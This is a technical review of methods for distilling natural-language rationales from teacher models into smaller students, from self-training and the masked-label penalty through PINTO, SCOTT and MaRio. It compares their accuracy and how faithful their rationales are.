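
Ordinary self-training produced most of the gain in accuracy, and the two teachers added about one point. The teachers improved the rationales much more, at least as measured by BLEU, which ordinary self-training had slightly lowered. Most of that improvement came from giving the rationalizer the answer as input, since it scored 19.4 BLEU even before self-training.

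BLEU is a poor guide here, however. With only 10 explained examples per class, the student scored 49.6% on ComVE, no better than chance. Yet its BLEU score was 15.6, higher than the 14.5 of the model trained on all the data, which got 86.2% right. The same experiment shows that self-training needs a model that is already somewhat competent. Zelikman and colleagues had found this with GPT-2, which was too weak to begin self-training even on arithmetic.

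The method also uses more annotation than the 100 training examples per class. Veerubhotla and colleagues used validation sets to decide when to stop training, and they list these at 9,842 pairs for e-SNLI and about 1,000 items for each of the other tasks. For ComVE, that is five times as many annotated items as the model trained on.

### A different rationale for every label

Veerubhotla and colleagues introduced the masked-label penalty to make rationales faithful. They define faithfulness in the usual way but test only whether the rationale depends on the label and supports it, which is an easier standard to meet.

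For their main test, they replaced the model's answer with each of the other possible answers and had the model continue with a rationale. They then counted the inputs for which every answer got a different rationale. They also measured simulatability.

| | Different rationale for each label | Simulatability |
|---|---|---|
| One self-trained model | 72.6% | 5.6 |
| Dual teachers without the penalty | 78.4% | 7.6 |
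| Dual teachers with the penalty | 88.7% | 7.9 |
| One model, all labels and rationales | – | 13.8 |

The penalty raised the share of inputs with distinct rationales by 10 points but raised simulatability by only 0.3. On e-SNLI, simulatability fell from 6.0 to 4.5. So most of the added variety did not help a simulator predict the answer. The test for distinct rationales counts any difference in wording, so it is easy to pass.

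Veerubhotla and colleagues illustrate the penalty's effect with examples, including a ComVE item that pairs "bats can fly perfectly" with "bats can ride bicycles". Without the penalty, the student gave the rationale "bats cannot ride bicycles" whichever sentence the researchers marked as nonsensical. With the penalty, it gave the rationale "bats cannot fly" when the first sentence was marked. The researchers concede that this rationale is false but call the behaviour desirable because it lets a user see why the model made its prediction.

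That can't be right in this case, because the researchers had inserted the answer. No belief about bats had led to it, and the model generated "bats cannot fly" to support a label it was given. If anything, the unpenalized student was more informative. Its rationale still described what was wrong with the bicycle sentence, and a reader could have noticed that this did not fit the inserted answer.

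Student models also generate arguments for their own wrong answers. When asked which sentence was nonsensical, "she shaved her eyes" or "she shaved her legs", one model chose the second and gave the explanation "legs are not razors."

The training procedure makes this likely. The rationalizer receives the input and the predictor's answer but no information about how the predictor reached it, so it can only learn to justify whatever label it is given. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) measured the same tendency in newer models by putting a wrong answer in the teacher's prompt. Teachers that worked from a supplied answer gave that wrong answer four to five times as often as teachers that had learned to work without one.

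In the guitar example, a predictor might answer "entailment" only because both sentences contain "black". The rationalizer would receive that label and write "a black mesh skirt is black clothing", and the student would learn to generate the label and rationale together. Given the label "contradiction", the rationalizer would write something else, so the pair would pass the test for distinct rationales, and the training data would not show that the predictor had relied on the shared word.

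## Large language models as teachers, 2022 to 2026

In 2022, researchers began to use much larger models as teachers. With about ten explained examples in its prompt, such a model could write rationales for thousands of other inputs, and a far smaller student could train on them. People now had to write explanations only for the teacher's prompt, not for the student's training set. STaR had begun with a similar prompt but used one model as both teacher and student.

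### The pipeline

Most versions follow the same four steps:

1. Write the exemplars. Researchers take a few inputs with known answers and write a rationale for each.
2. Generate rationales. They put the exemplars in front of every training input, and the teacher continues with a rationale and an answer. They can take its single most likely output or sample several different ones.
3. Filter. If they have the correct labels, they can discard every rationale that ends in a wrong answer. If they don't, the teacher's mistakes usually stay in the data.
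4. Fine-tune the student on what remains.

In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022), Ho, Schmid and Yun prompted the teacher with the phrase "Let's think step by step" instead of exemplars. They trained the student to generate the rationale and then the answer as one text, as Magister, Mallinson and colleagues did in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022).

### Two tasks for one student

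Li, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better*, wrote seven exemplars per dataset for GPT-3 and compared three ways of generating rationales:

- GPT-3 writes a rationale and then an answer, and the rationale stays only if the answer is correct.
- GPT-3 sees the correct answer and justifies it, which gives every question an answer-conditioned rationale.
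- GPT-3 tries the first way, and the second way fills the gaps where it answered wrongly. STaR uses hints in a similar way.

Their students were T5 models that learned two tasks. In the first, the student read a question and gave only the answer. In the second, it generated the rationale alone, the answer followed by the rationale, or the rationale followed by the answer, depending on the version. The loss was

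L = α · L_answer + (1 − α) · L_explanation

If a question had no rationale, only the first term applied. At test time, the student performed only the first task, so it did not generate a rationale before its answer.

The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy of a student with 220 million parameters across nine combinations of three ways of generating rationales and three versions of the second task. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that depend on several unstated facts, and OpenbookQA has science questions with four options.

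| | Answers only | With GPT-3's rationales |
|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 63.1% | 63.7–64.5% |
| StrategyQA | 58.6% | 60.3–61.1% |
| OpenbookQA | 58.1% | 58.7–60.7% |

All nine combinations did better than training on answers alone, but by less than three points. The gains on the first two datasets may be slightly inflated, because Li, Chen and colleagues tried nine values of α and apparently chose among them on the same questions they used to report accuracy, while the baseline had no α to choose. Accuracy on StrategyQA was measured on only about 229 questions, so the largest gain there is five or six more correct answers. OpenbookQA had a separate test set, so its result is the most trustworthy of the three.

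Rationales helped more when training data was scarce. With 50 to 200 CommonsenseQA questions, they raised accuracy by 6 to 8 points, though it was still low (29% with 50 questions, compared with 20% for guessing). With 400 questions, the gain was 2 points. The best α rose from 0.1 to 0.6 over the same range, so the smallest training sets did best with the most weight on explanations.

In the best-known result, a 3-billion-parameter T5 trained with rationales scored 82.5% on CommonsenseQA, 9.5 points above a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 60 times its size (73.0%). A prompted GPT-3 scored 80.8%, less than two points below the T5. The same T5 scored 81.8% when trained on answers alone, so the rationales added only 0.7 points. On OpenbookQA, the T5 trained with rationales scored 78.6%, and the best prompted GPT-3 scored 83.4%.

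Hase and colleagues had trained T5 on human explanations in much the same way and found no benefit. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers' explanations were too poor to help, and the low quality of those in CoS-E makes this plausible. But their main comparison doesn't include a student trained on human explanations for the same questions, so it can't separate the effect of explanation quality from the effects of other differences between the studies.

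### Distilling step-by-step

Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, used the version of the second task in which the student generates the rationale alone. Their main teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, and their prompts contained about ten exemplars. Their students were T5 models with 220 million, 770 million and 11 billion parameters. A prefix in front of the input tells the student which output to generate. For the guitar example, with [premise] and [hypothesis] again standing for the two sentences, the training strings are:

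| Prefix | Text the student reads | Text it learns to generate |
|---|---|---|
| Label | premise: [premise] hypothesis: [hypothesis] | entailment |
| Rationale | premise: [premise] hypothesis: [hypothesis] | a black mesh skirt is black clothing |

If o is the answer and e the teacher's rationale, the losses for one example are

L_label = − log P(o | x, label prefix)

L_rationale = − log P(e | x, rationale prefix)

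L = L_label + λ · L_rationale

The weight λ sets how much the rationales count. The answer o can be a human label or, if no label exists, the teacher's prediction.

The student needs no rationale at test time because it learned to answer without one as input. Researchers use the label prefix, and the answer takes no more computation than one from an ordinary classifier. In a design like CAGE's, a large model that writes the rationales would have to run for every new question.

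The drawback of this efficient approach is that separate prefixes make the answer and the rationale independent given the input, so they can contradict each other. SCOTT, another 2023 paper, criticizes multi-task training for this loose connection.

Hsieh and colleagues tested the method on e-SNLI, CommonsenseQA, ANLI (a harder inference dataset) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). These are the accuracies of the 220-million-parameter student with all the training data:

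| | e-SNLI | ANLI | CommonsenseQA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 88.4% | 43.6% | 62.2% | 62.6% |
| Rationale and label as one text | 88.9% | 43.5% | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Two tasks, 20-billion-parameter teacher | 89.1% | 48.2% | 63.3% | 63.0% |
| Two tasks, 540-billion-parameter teacher | 89.5% | 49.6% | 63.3% | 65.5% |

Rationales had almost no effect on the student's performance, or slightly hurt it, when the student had to generate the rationale and the label as one text. When these were two separate tasks, rationales helped on every dataset, and most on ANLI. Rationales from the smaller teacher, GPT-NeoX, produced nearly all of the larger teacher's gain on CommonsenseQA and about three quarters of it on ANLI. They produced only about an eighth of the gain on SVAMP, so good rationales for arithmetic evidently required a stronger teacher.

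The student needed 12.5% of e-SNLI, 25% of ANLI, 75% of CommonsenseQA and 80% of SVAMP to beat a model trained on all the labels in each dataset. The e-SNLI figure is so low partly because more data hardly helps on that dataset, so a small gain in accuracy corresponds to a large saving in data. The student scored above 88.4% with an eighth of the examples and 89.5% with all of them, which means the other seven eighths added about one point at most.

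With human labels, some students also outperformed PaLM, which was prompted to reason before answering. On e-SNLI, the smallest student did so with 0.1% of the training set (roughly 550 pairs). Beating PaLM needed a student with 770 million parameters on ANLI and SVAMP, and one with 11 billion on CommonsenseQA. Without human labels, the largest student beat PaLM on three datasets. On SVAMP, which has only 800 training problems, it caught up with PaLM after Hsieh and colleagues added unlabelled problems from another dataset of 2,305 problems.

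The method can fail when the teacher is weak. In *Beyond Answers*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2024) tested it with teachers of 3 and 7 billion parameters and averaged the results over six question-answering datasets. Students with 80 and 250 million parameters did slightly better with it than with ordinary fine-tuning, but a student with 780 million scored 66.1%, compared with 70.3% for fine-tuning. With ordinary distillation on the teachers' labels, the same student scored 65.4%, so the teachers' wrong answers may have hurt it more than their rationales did. With fine-tuning alone, it scored higher than both teachers, which averaged 64.5% and 59.9%.

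The alternative that Tian and colleagues propose, TinyLLM, uses both teachers at once. The student has one prefix for the correct answer and one for each teacher's rationales:

L = L_answer + α₁ · L_teacher 1 + α₂ · L_teacher 2

TinyLLM gives the teachers the correct answer before they write their rationales. Its largest student averaged 73.9% accuracy, 3.6 points above fine-tuning. Withholding the answers from the teachers lowered accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 64.3% to 60.9%, but lowered it on OpenbookQA by only 0.6 points. Such hints may help when teachers are weak, because their rationales would otherwise often support wrong answers. This could explain why the result differs from the later finding that hints made mathematical rationales worse.

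### Many chains per question

*Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) kept the rationale-first order. The teacher was a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, and the students were Meta's publicly available OPT models, with 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Given a prompt with about ten exemplars, the teacher generated 30 chains of thought for each question, with enough randomness to make them differ. That comes to about 290,000 chains for CommonsenseQA.

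Before distillation, Li, Hessel and colleagues prompted the largest student with examples that included explanations. It scored 17.9% on CommonsenseQA, slightly worse than guessing.

The student did far better after distillation. The next table covers the setting without correct labels, where the student also trains on chains that end in wrong answers. In the rows with random chains, the student generates 30 chains for each test question and takes the most common answer as its prediction. QuaRel has two-option questions about everyday physics, such as which of two surfaces is rougher.

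| Training data per question | CommonsenseQA | QuaRel | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's answer only | 62.7% | 65.6% | 59.8% |
| Teacher's most likely chain | 64.6% | 64.7% | 48.8% |
| 1 random chain | 53.4% | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| 5 random chains | 63.0% | 66.2% | 37.6% |
| 10 random chains | 62.4% | 70.1% | 51.8% |
| 20 random chains | 64.1% | 71.2% | 59.8% |
| 30 random chains | 64.7% | 73.0% | 57.8% |

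Li, Hessel and colleagues conclude that sampling many chains of thought from the teacher is essential. On QuaRel and OpenbookQA, training on 30 sampled chains worked clearly better than training on the teacher's most likely chain. On CommonsenseQA, the 30 chains were only 0.1 points better than the most likely chain, so most of the rise from 53.4% to 64.7% as more chains were sampled made up for the noise in random samples. On OpenbookQA, training on the teacher's answers alone worked better than training on 30 chains.

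Using the correct labels, the researchers discarded every chain that reached a wrong answer, which removed between 34% and 45% of the chains, depending on the dataset. The student then scored 67.0%, 83.8% and 67.0% on the three datasets, compared with 63.0%, 59.0% and 60.2% when it trained on correct answers alone. With 50 chains per question instead of 30, it scored 67.2%, 84.9% and 67.0%, so the extra chains added little.

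To test whether some chains matter more than others, they also cut the data to about five correct chains per question by selecting the most diverse chains, selecting those to which the teacher gave the highest probability, or keeping more chains for open-ended questions. Selecting for diversity helped somewhat, but random selection often did about as well, and no selection matched the full set of 30.

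The clearest benefit came in a test on film reviews that annotators had edited slightly, typically to reverse the sentiment. A student trained only on labels scored 96.1% on the original reviews and 81.6% on the edited ones, while a student trained on chains scored 95.5% and 92.0%. Shortcuts tend to fail on edited inputs like these, as in the guitar example with the red skirt.

Crowdworkers compared pairs of chains of thought, with the final answers removed, and chose the one that was more coherent, fluent and likely to lead to a correct answer. They preferred the distilled student's chains to the undistilled student's in 59% of 900 cases. They preferred the distilled student's chains to GPT-3's in 47% of a random sample and in 51% of the cases where both models were right, and neither figure differed significantly from 50%. This version of GPT-3 was not the one that taught the student, so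 these ratings don't directly compare the student with its teacher.

A second comparison was less favourable to the student. Li, Chen and colleagues had three annotators trained in language processing compare explanations from their 3-billion-parameter T5 and from GPT-3 on 100 questions that both models had answered correctly. The annotators preferred T5's explanation 14 times and GPT-3's 42 times, and judged the other 44 pairs to be ties. Their expertise may have made them more demanding than crowdworkers.

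Both sets of ratings measure only plausibility, as Li, Hessel and colleagues acknowledge. They saw many chains that looked promising until the model gave a wrong answer in the last few words.

### Choosing rationales to suit the student

Generating dozens of chains per question is expensive, and many add little. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation*, select a few with a method called MoRSD. Its main criterion is how much a rationale helps the student reach the correct answer before any distillation has taken place. If q is the question, r the rationale and a the correct answer, the rationale's difficulty is

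RD = PPL(a | r, q) / PPL(a | q)

PPL is perplexity, which is lower when the student gives the answer a higher probability. For a one-token answer, it is 1 divided by the token's probability. If a student gives the correct answer a probability of 0.2 from the question alone and 0.8 when the rationale is added, its perplexity falls from 5 to 1.25, so RD is 1.25/5, or 0.25. An RD above 1 means that the rationale made the correct answer less likely.

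The selection has three stages. The first removes enough rationales with wrong conclusions to bring the dataset to a chosen accuracy. The second repeatedly finds the two rationales for a question that share the largest proportion of three-word sequences and discards one of them at random, until six remain. The third keeps the three with the lowest RD.

RD is closely related to simulatability, with the student as the observer, predicting the correct answer. Like simulatability, it favours a rationale that simply states the answer, which would teach the student nothing about how to solve the next problem.

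Yan and colleagues tested students based on Flan-T5, a version of T5 with extra training on instructions, against the method of Ho, Schmid and Yun. The 250-million-parameter student improved from 60.8% to 65.7% on StrategyQA, from 4.4% to 7.0% on GSM8K, and from 67.1% to 99.6% on a task that requires tracking objects as people swap them. The average gain over eight tests was 6.0 points, or 2.2 without the object-tracking task. The paper also reports two averages, 59.5% and 60.7%, for the same small student on the same four tests, so differences of about a point mean little.

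MoRSD keeps some rationales that lead to a wrong answer, provided their RD is low, and pairs them with the correct answer. This raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.3 points on four tests compared with using only correct rationales. Replacing the correct answers with the teacher's own lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 4.5 points, so correct labels mattered much more than the added rationales. Keeping faulty rationales may also do harm that accuracy doesn't measure, because a student trained on an argument for one answer followed by a different answer learns to disregard its own rationale.

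### Limiting how the teacher reasons

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Rationale Distillation via Reasoning Space Compression*, suspected that students suffer when a teacher solves similar problems in different ways. Their method, D-RPC, has the teacher choose from a shared bank of solution outlines, such as "compute the unit rate, then combine quantities":

1. The teacher, GPT-5.1, assigns every question a category and a more specific aim, such as "compute unit rate".
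2. It solves 5% of the questions and records an outline for each. A clustering algorithm groups questions with similar aims, and their outlines form the bank.
3. For each training question, a search retrieves the closest outlines. The teacher picks or adapts one and writes a full rationale that follows it.
4. If the teacher finds a new outline that leads to a correct answer, it goes into a buffer, and the method periodically merges the buffer into the bank.
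5. The student trains on the outline, the rationale and the answer as one text.

The theoretical case for the bank rests on the entropy of the training text. If Π is the outline, R the rationale, A the answer and K the number of outlines in the bank, then

H(Π, R, A | X) ≤ log K + H(R | X, Π) + H(A | X, Π, R)

A smaller bank of outlines lowers log K and makes the text easier to predict, but it leaves more questions without a suitable outline. Of five banks tested on GSM8K, the one with 75 outlines did best, although its lead of about one point was not much larger than the variation between runs.

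On average over five benchmarks, D-RPC raised Llama 3.1 8B to 73.8%, compared with 70.2% for distillation from ordinary chains of thought, and Qwen 3 1.7B to 73.2%, compared with 67.6%. But Yang and colleagues also ran controls that kept the prompt and output format and changed the outlines. The results below are for AQUA (multiple-choice algebra) and MATH (competition problems):

| | AQUA, Llama | AQUA, Qwen | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen |
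|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chains of thought | 64.0% | 59.9% | 41.6% | 49.2% |
| D-RPC | 67.5% | 74.8% | 48.8% | 59.7% |
| D-RPC with no outline | 66.5% | 72.2% | 48.9% | 60.1% |
| D-RPC with random outlines | 65.8% | 73.9% | 48.9% | 60.1% |
| D-RPC, correct answers only | 65.8% | 74.3% | 48.8% | 60.4% |

The outlines contributed very little. On MATH, the students did just as well without them. On AQUA, Qwen kept 12 of its 15 points of improvement without them, and the lost points amount to about six of the 254 test questions. Most of the gain must therefore have come from the prompt and the structured output format.

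The bank made the teacher consistent. On AQUA, the teacher used 435 different outlines for 9,922 rationales, compared with 4,495 for 9,609 rationales when it had no outline to follow. This tenfold reduction barely changed the students' accuracy, so inconsistent teaching was probably not what had limited it. Discarding rationales with wrong answers also made little difference, although it removed about a fifth of the MATH rationales.

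### Learning from reasoning models

Since 2025, many teachers have been reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer. These chains include false starts, checks and corrections, and can run to thousands of words.

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the practice popular with its report on DeepSeek-R1 (2025). Its researchers used R1 to prepare about 800,000 training examples, most of them reasoning traces. They then fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on these examples, without using reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, the 32-billion-parameter student model solved 72.6% of the problems, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%. The smallest student model solved 28.9%. The exam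 has only 30 problems, but the gap between the two 32-billion-parameter models is wide.

These students have to write out their reasoning for every question, which takes extra computation that Hsieh and colleagues designed their method to avoid. But because the reasoning comes first, the answer can depend on it.

Researchers soon asked how many reasoning traces a student needs. *s1* (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on a small, carefully chosen set called s1K. The model outperformed o1-preview, OpenAI's first public reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition mathematics. *s1* also controlled how long the model reasoned at test time, so the result was not due to the training data alone. *LIMO* (2025) explains such results by proposing that a few examples are enough if the base model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining. The OPT students of 2023 had at most 1.3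 billion parameters and much less knowledge, which may partly explain why they benefited from 30 reasoning traces per question.

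## Making the answer and the rationale agree, 2022 to 2025

A student model can learn to write good rationales but still base its answers on the question alone. Asked the StrategyQA question "Would someone with back pain enjoy picking strawberries?", a student might write that picking strawberries means hours of bending over, which is a sound reason to answer "no". But if it answers "no" only because most training questions that mention pain have that answer, a different rationale would not have changed its answer.

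Ordinary distillation does little to prevent this. Its loss rewards a correct answer equally whether the student got it from the rationale or from a shortcut in the question, and the shortcut is often easier to learn. Between 2022 and 2025, researchers tried several changes to training. Some were meant to make the answer depend on the rationale, while others only made the two match more often, which is weaker evidence that the student used the rationale to reach its answer.

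### PINTO: a penalty for confidence

*PINTO* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2022) splits the work between two models. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, writes the rationales from a prompt with seven explained examples. Its weights stay frozen, so it can't learn shortcuts from the training data. A T5 model with 220 million parameters takes the rationales as input and chooses the answer.

GPT-NeoX writes a separate rationale for each answer option, without being told which is correct. One question asks what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen, and the options include an inkwell, a desk drawer and a blotter. For the blotter, a good rationale is "Blotting paper absorbs liquids like ink well." The researchers assume GPT-NeoX will struggle to find true facts that support the desk drawer as an answer. If it wrote only one rationale per question, that rationale would often reveal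 an answer, leaving T5 nothing to decide.

T5 reads the question q, the options A and one rationale rᵢ, and scores the matching option aᵢ by the average log-probability of its tokens. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. If R is the set of rationales, R′ a corrupted version of it and a* the correct answer, training minimizes the sum of two losses:

L_standard = − log P(a* | q, A, R)

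L_corrupted = − Σᵢ Q′(aᵢ) · log P(aᵢ | q, A, R′)

A coin toss decides how to corrupt the rationales in each batch, either by hiding them from T5 completely or by replacing 30% of their tokens with random ones. The target Q′ gives the correct answer a probability of 1 − ε + ε/n and every other option ε/n, where n is the number of options. With five options and an illustrative ε of 0.2, the target is 0.84 for the blotter and 0.04 for each of the others. Training therefore penalizes T5 for being more confident than that without a usable rationale.

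The target still favours the correct answer. Even with the rationales hidden, T5 learns to choose the blotter, but with less confidence. This may be why hiding the rationales on its own lowered the leakage-adjusted simulatability score on three of four datasets, compared with training without any penalty.

The table compares the full method with the same pipeline without the penalty. QASC has science questions with eight options.

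| | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA | OpenbookQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, T5 without rationales | 58.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% | 35.6% |
| Accuracy, pipeline without penalty | 59.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% | 37.5% |
| Accuracy, PINTO | 61.7% | 60.9% | 58.9% | 37.8% |
| Corrected score, pipeline without penalty | 18.8 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 37.9 |
| Corrected score, PINTO | 24.2 | 3.4 | 18.0 | 39.0 |

The penalty improved both measures on every dataset, though sometimes only slightly. PINTO also did better on unfamiliar data. After training on CommonsenseQA, it scored 42.3% on QASC, compared with 39.2% for T5 without rationales.

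In a more direct test, Wang, Chan and colleagues gave T5 rationales that GPT-NeoX had written for a different, randomly chosen question. PINTO's accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 1.6 on OpenbookQA, compared with 0.9 and 0.4 without the penalty. They take the larger drop as evidence of faithfulness. But even with irrelevant rationales, PINTO scored about 59% on CommonsenseQA, as much as the model trained without rationales. PINTO probably still got most of its correct answers from the question and the options, so the penalty had made its answers only a little more dependent on the rationales.

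### SCOTT: learning to follow a wrong rationale

PINTO has to run GPT-NeoX several times for every new question. In *SCOTT*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) returned to a single student that writes a rationale and then an answer. They suspected that the teacher caused part of the mismatch between rationales and answers. Of 100 sampled rationales that GPT-3 wrote for StrategyQA, 42 added no information to the question and 37 did not justify the answer. A student trained on such pairs learns that answers need not follow from rationales.

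Their teacher was again GPT-NeoX, which received the correct answer and generated a rationale for it. With greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, its rationale for the strawberry question began with two true but irrelevant statements: "The back is a part of the body. The back is not a fruit."

Contrastive decoding runs the teacher twice at each step, once with the correct answer a* in the prompt and once with a wrong or empty answer a′. It then picks the token t with the highest value of

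log P(t | a*) + log [P(t | a*) / P(t | a′)]

Both probabilities also depend on the question and the text so far. The second term favours tokens that become more likely because of the correct answer. Suppose that the teacher has written "The" and can continue with "back" or "spine". These probabilities are invented:

| Next word | Probability if the answer is "no" | Probability if the answer is "yes" | Score |
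|---|---|---|---|
| back | 0.30 | 0.30 | log 0.30 + log 1 = −1.2 |
| spine | 0.20 | 0.05 | log 0.20 + log 4 = −0.2 |

Contrastive decoding would choose "spine" where greedy decoding would choose "back". When the wrong answer was "yes", the teacher wrote that the spine supports the body and that someone with back pain could not pick strawberries.

Annotators judged that 48% of rationales from greedy decoding supported the answer on StrategyQA, compared with 58% when the contrast was an empty answer and 63% when it was a wrong one. Even in the best case, more than a third failed, and the annotators' agreement was only fair (0.26, where 0 is chance). Some of the improved rationales are also odd. The teacher's rationale for why a dozen pickles are not good for high blood pressure was that they contain 0.5 grams of sodium and that the recommended daily intake is 2,400 milligrams, which if anything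 suggests that the pickles are harmless.

The second part of the method changes how the student trains. For the strawberry question, it works like this:

1. The teacher justifies the correct answer, "no". The student reads the question with the keyword "Factual" and learns to generate the rationale followed by "no".
2. The teacher receives "yes" as though it were correct and justifies that. An invented example is "Gentle exercise relieves back pain, and picking strawberries is gentle exercise."
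3. The researchers change the keyword to "Counterfactual" and place this second rationale in the student's output. The student learns to continue with "yes".

If r′ is the rationale for the wrong answer a′, the losses are

L_factual = − log P(r, a* | q)

L_counterfactual = − log P(a′ | q, r′)

and training minimizes their sum. The second loss covers only the answer, so the student doesn't learn to write bad rationales. Because the same question now has different answers depending on the rationale, a shortcut from the question alone no longer works.

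The keyword creates another shortcut on yes-or-no questions, though, because the wrong answer is always the opposite of the correct one. A student could lower the second loss by reversing its usual answer whenever "Counterfactual" appears, without using the rationale. This doesn't work with five or eight options, because the researchers choose the wrong answer at random.

Wang, Wang and colleagues trained T5 students with 3 billion parameters on four datasets. Students trained on contrastive rationales generally got higher simulatability scores than those trained on greedy ones, and the counterfactual loss raised the scores further. Accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers name the leakage-adjusted score as their measure, but the formula they give is plain simulatability, with no correction for leakage. The correction would have mattered here because contrastive decoding favours words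 that reveal the answer.

Their editing tests are better evidence. In the first, they replaced half the tokens in each student's rationale with random ones. A student trained on human rationales lost as little as 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA, so it had largely ignored what it wrote. Students trained on contrastive rationales lost more, and adding the counterfactual loss increased the drop further. In the second test, they replaced the students' rationales with ones the teacher had written with the correct answer in its prompt. SCOTT's students gained the most from these, but such rationales often state the answer, so a student could benefit just by repeating it.

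Larger students were more accurate but had lower simulatability scores. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at answering without their rationales. If so, the problem would grow as students improve.

Xie, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation*, found that SCOTT produced much less accurate students than ordinary distillation on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks. A Llama student with 7 billion parameters scored 43.1% with SCOTT and 58.5% with ordinary distillation. A Mistral student of the same size scored 31.9% and 72.5%. The comparison may not have reproduced the whole method, because contrastive decoding needs the teacher's token probabilities and the teacher was ChatGPT, a closed model.

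### Does the order decide faithfulness?

Wang, Wang and colleagues put the rationale before the answer because the rationale has no effect on the answer in the answer-first order or in multi-task training like that of Hsieh and colleagues. They conclude that the rationale's faithfulness in these cases "is not guaranteed in the first place".

This is correct as stated, but it does not imply that such rationales cannot be faithful. A rationale is faithful if it accurately describes the computation behind the answer, and it can do that even if it comes after the answer and did not help to cause it.

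In the guitar example, suppose a model's internal state represents that the skirt is clothing and is black, and this makes "entailment" more likely. If the model also uses that state to write "a black mesh skirt is black clothing", the rationale is accurate even though it had no influence on the label, because the two outputs have a common cause. The same could happen in a multi-task student, since one set of weights performs both tasks.

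This shows only that an answer-first rationale can be faithful. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that their answer-first models' answers and rationales depended on some of the same input words, which is consistent with a common cause but doesn't prove one. Writing the rationale first doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. Student models can ignore rationales they have already written, which is why SCOTT needs its counterfactual loss.

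Wang, Chan and colleagues had compared the two orders directly. They trained T5 students with 220 million parameters on rationales from GPT-NeoX, once in each order:

| | Accuracy, rationale-first | Accuracy, answer-first | Corrected score, rationale-first | Corrected score, answer-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 52.0% | 55.8% | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| StrategyQA | 50.2% | 54.6% | 1.3 | −2.7 |
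| OpenbookQA | 48.9% | 50.3% | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| QASC | 33.3% | 34.5% | 31.8 | 18.5 |

On all four datasets, the rationale-first students were less accurate, but their rationales were more useful for predicting their answers. Poor rationales from GPT-NeoX could explain both results. The model answered only 38% of the CommonsenseQA questions correctly when it reasoned first, so its rationales were probably often poor, and a student that follows a poor rationale gives a wrong answer that matches it. The comparison supports the view that the order of rationale and answer affects their consistency, but simulatability doesn't measure how accurately the students described their own computation.

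The rationale-first order does have a practical advantage. Researchers can edit the rationale and see whether the answer changes, as they did with SCOTT.

### MaRio: rewards for good rationales

Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, also used the rationale-first order, but they rewarded the quality of the rationale instead of its effect on the answer. Their method, MaRio, starts with a T5 student of about 0.7 billion parameters trained on GPT-3's rationales. The student generates new rationales and answers, and automatic measures score them. For each measure, the method sorts the outputs into bins by score and marks each output with a token for its bin. The student then trains on the marked outputs and learns what good and bad ones look like. At test time, it receives the tokens for the best bins.

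There are four rewards:

- Plausibility: a score from 0 to 1 from VERA, a separate T5 model with 11 billion parameters that judges whether a statement makes sense.
- Consistency: P(o | q, r) − P(o | q), where o is the correct answer, q the question and r the rationale. Two other models, trained to answer with and without rationales, supply the probabilities.
- Diversity: the share of two-word sequences in the rationale that are distinct, multiplied by the same share for three-word and four-word sequences.
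- Correctness: 1 if the student's answer is correct and 0 if it isn't.

The diversity reward is meant to prevent repetition. "The snow leopard is a cat. The snow leopard is a cat." contains 11 two-word sequences, 10 three-word sequences and 9 four-word sequences, but only 6 of each are distinct. Its score is therefore 6/11 · 6/10 · 6/9, or about 0.22.

None of these rewards measures faithfulness. Consistency comes closest, but it rewards a rationale for supporting the correct answer, even if the student gives a different one. If the student were going to answer "yes" to the strawberry question, its rationale would still earn more by arguing for "no", the correct answer. Ramnath and colleagues acknowledge that plausibility, consistency and diversity do not depend on what the student predicts. A student that answered directly from the question, without using its rationale, could earn the maximum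 on all four rewards if it also wrote a good argument for the correct answer.

MaRio worked well for improving rationales and answers. For each dataset, the next table compares the better MaRio variant with the student it started from. The task in NumerSense is to fill in missing numbers. The last column gives the share of questions for which most annotators preferred only MaRio's rationale.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Consistency before | Consistency after | Annotators preferred MaRio |
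|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 57.6% | 65.1% | −0.02 | 0.04 | 83% |
| QuaRel | 77.0% | 79.9% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 75% |
| OpenbookQA | 63.7% | 66.1% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 71% |
| NumerSense | 46.2% | 55.3% | 0.17 | 0.23 | 67% |
| QASC | 58.6% | 60.2% | 0.19 | 0.19 | 67% |

The annotators' preference was much clearer than the changes in the automatic scores. The same happened when Ramnath and colleagues compared MaRio with a version of STaR's filter on OpenbookQA. The two methods had nearly the same accuracy (66.1% and 65.9%) and the same plausibility score (0.55), but annotators preferred MaRio's rationale for 70% of the questions and the other method's for 23%. Filtering by correct answers alone evidently left room for better rationales. But the annotators saw the correct answer, so they too judged how well a rationale supported that answer, not how the student had reached its own.

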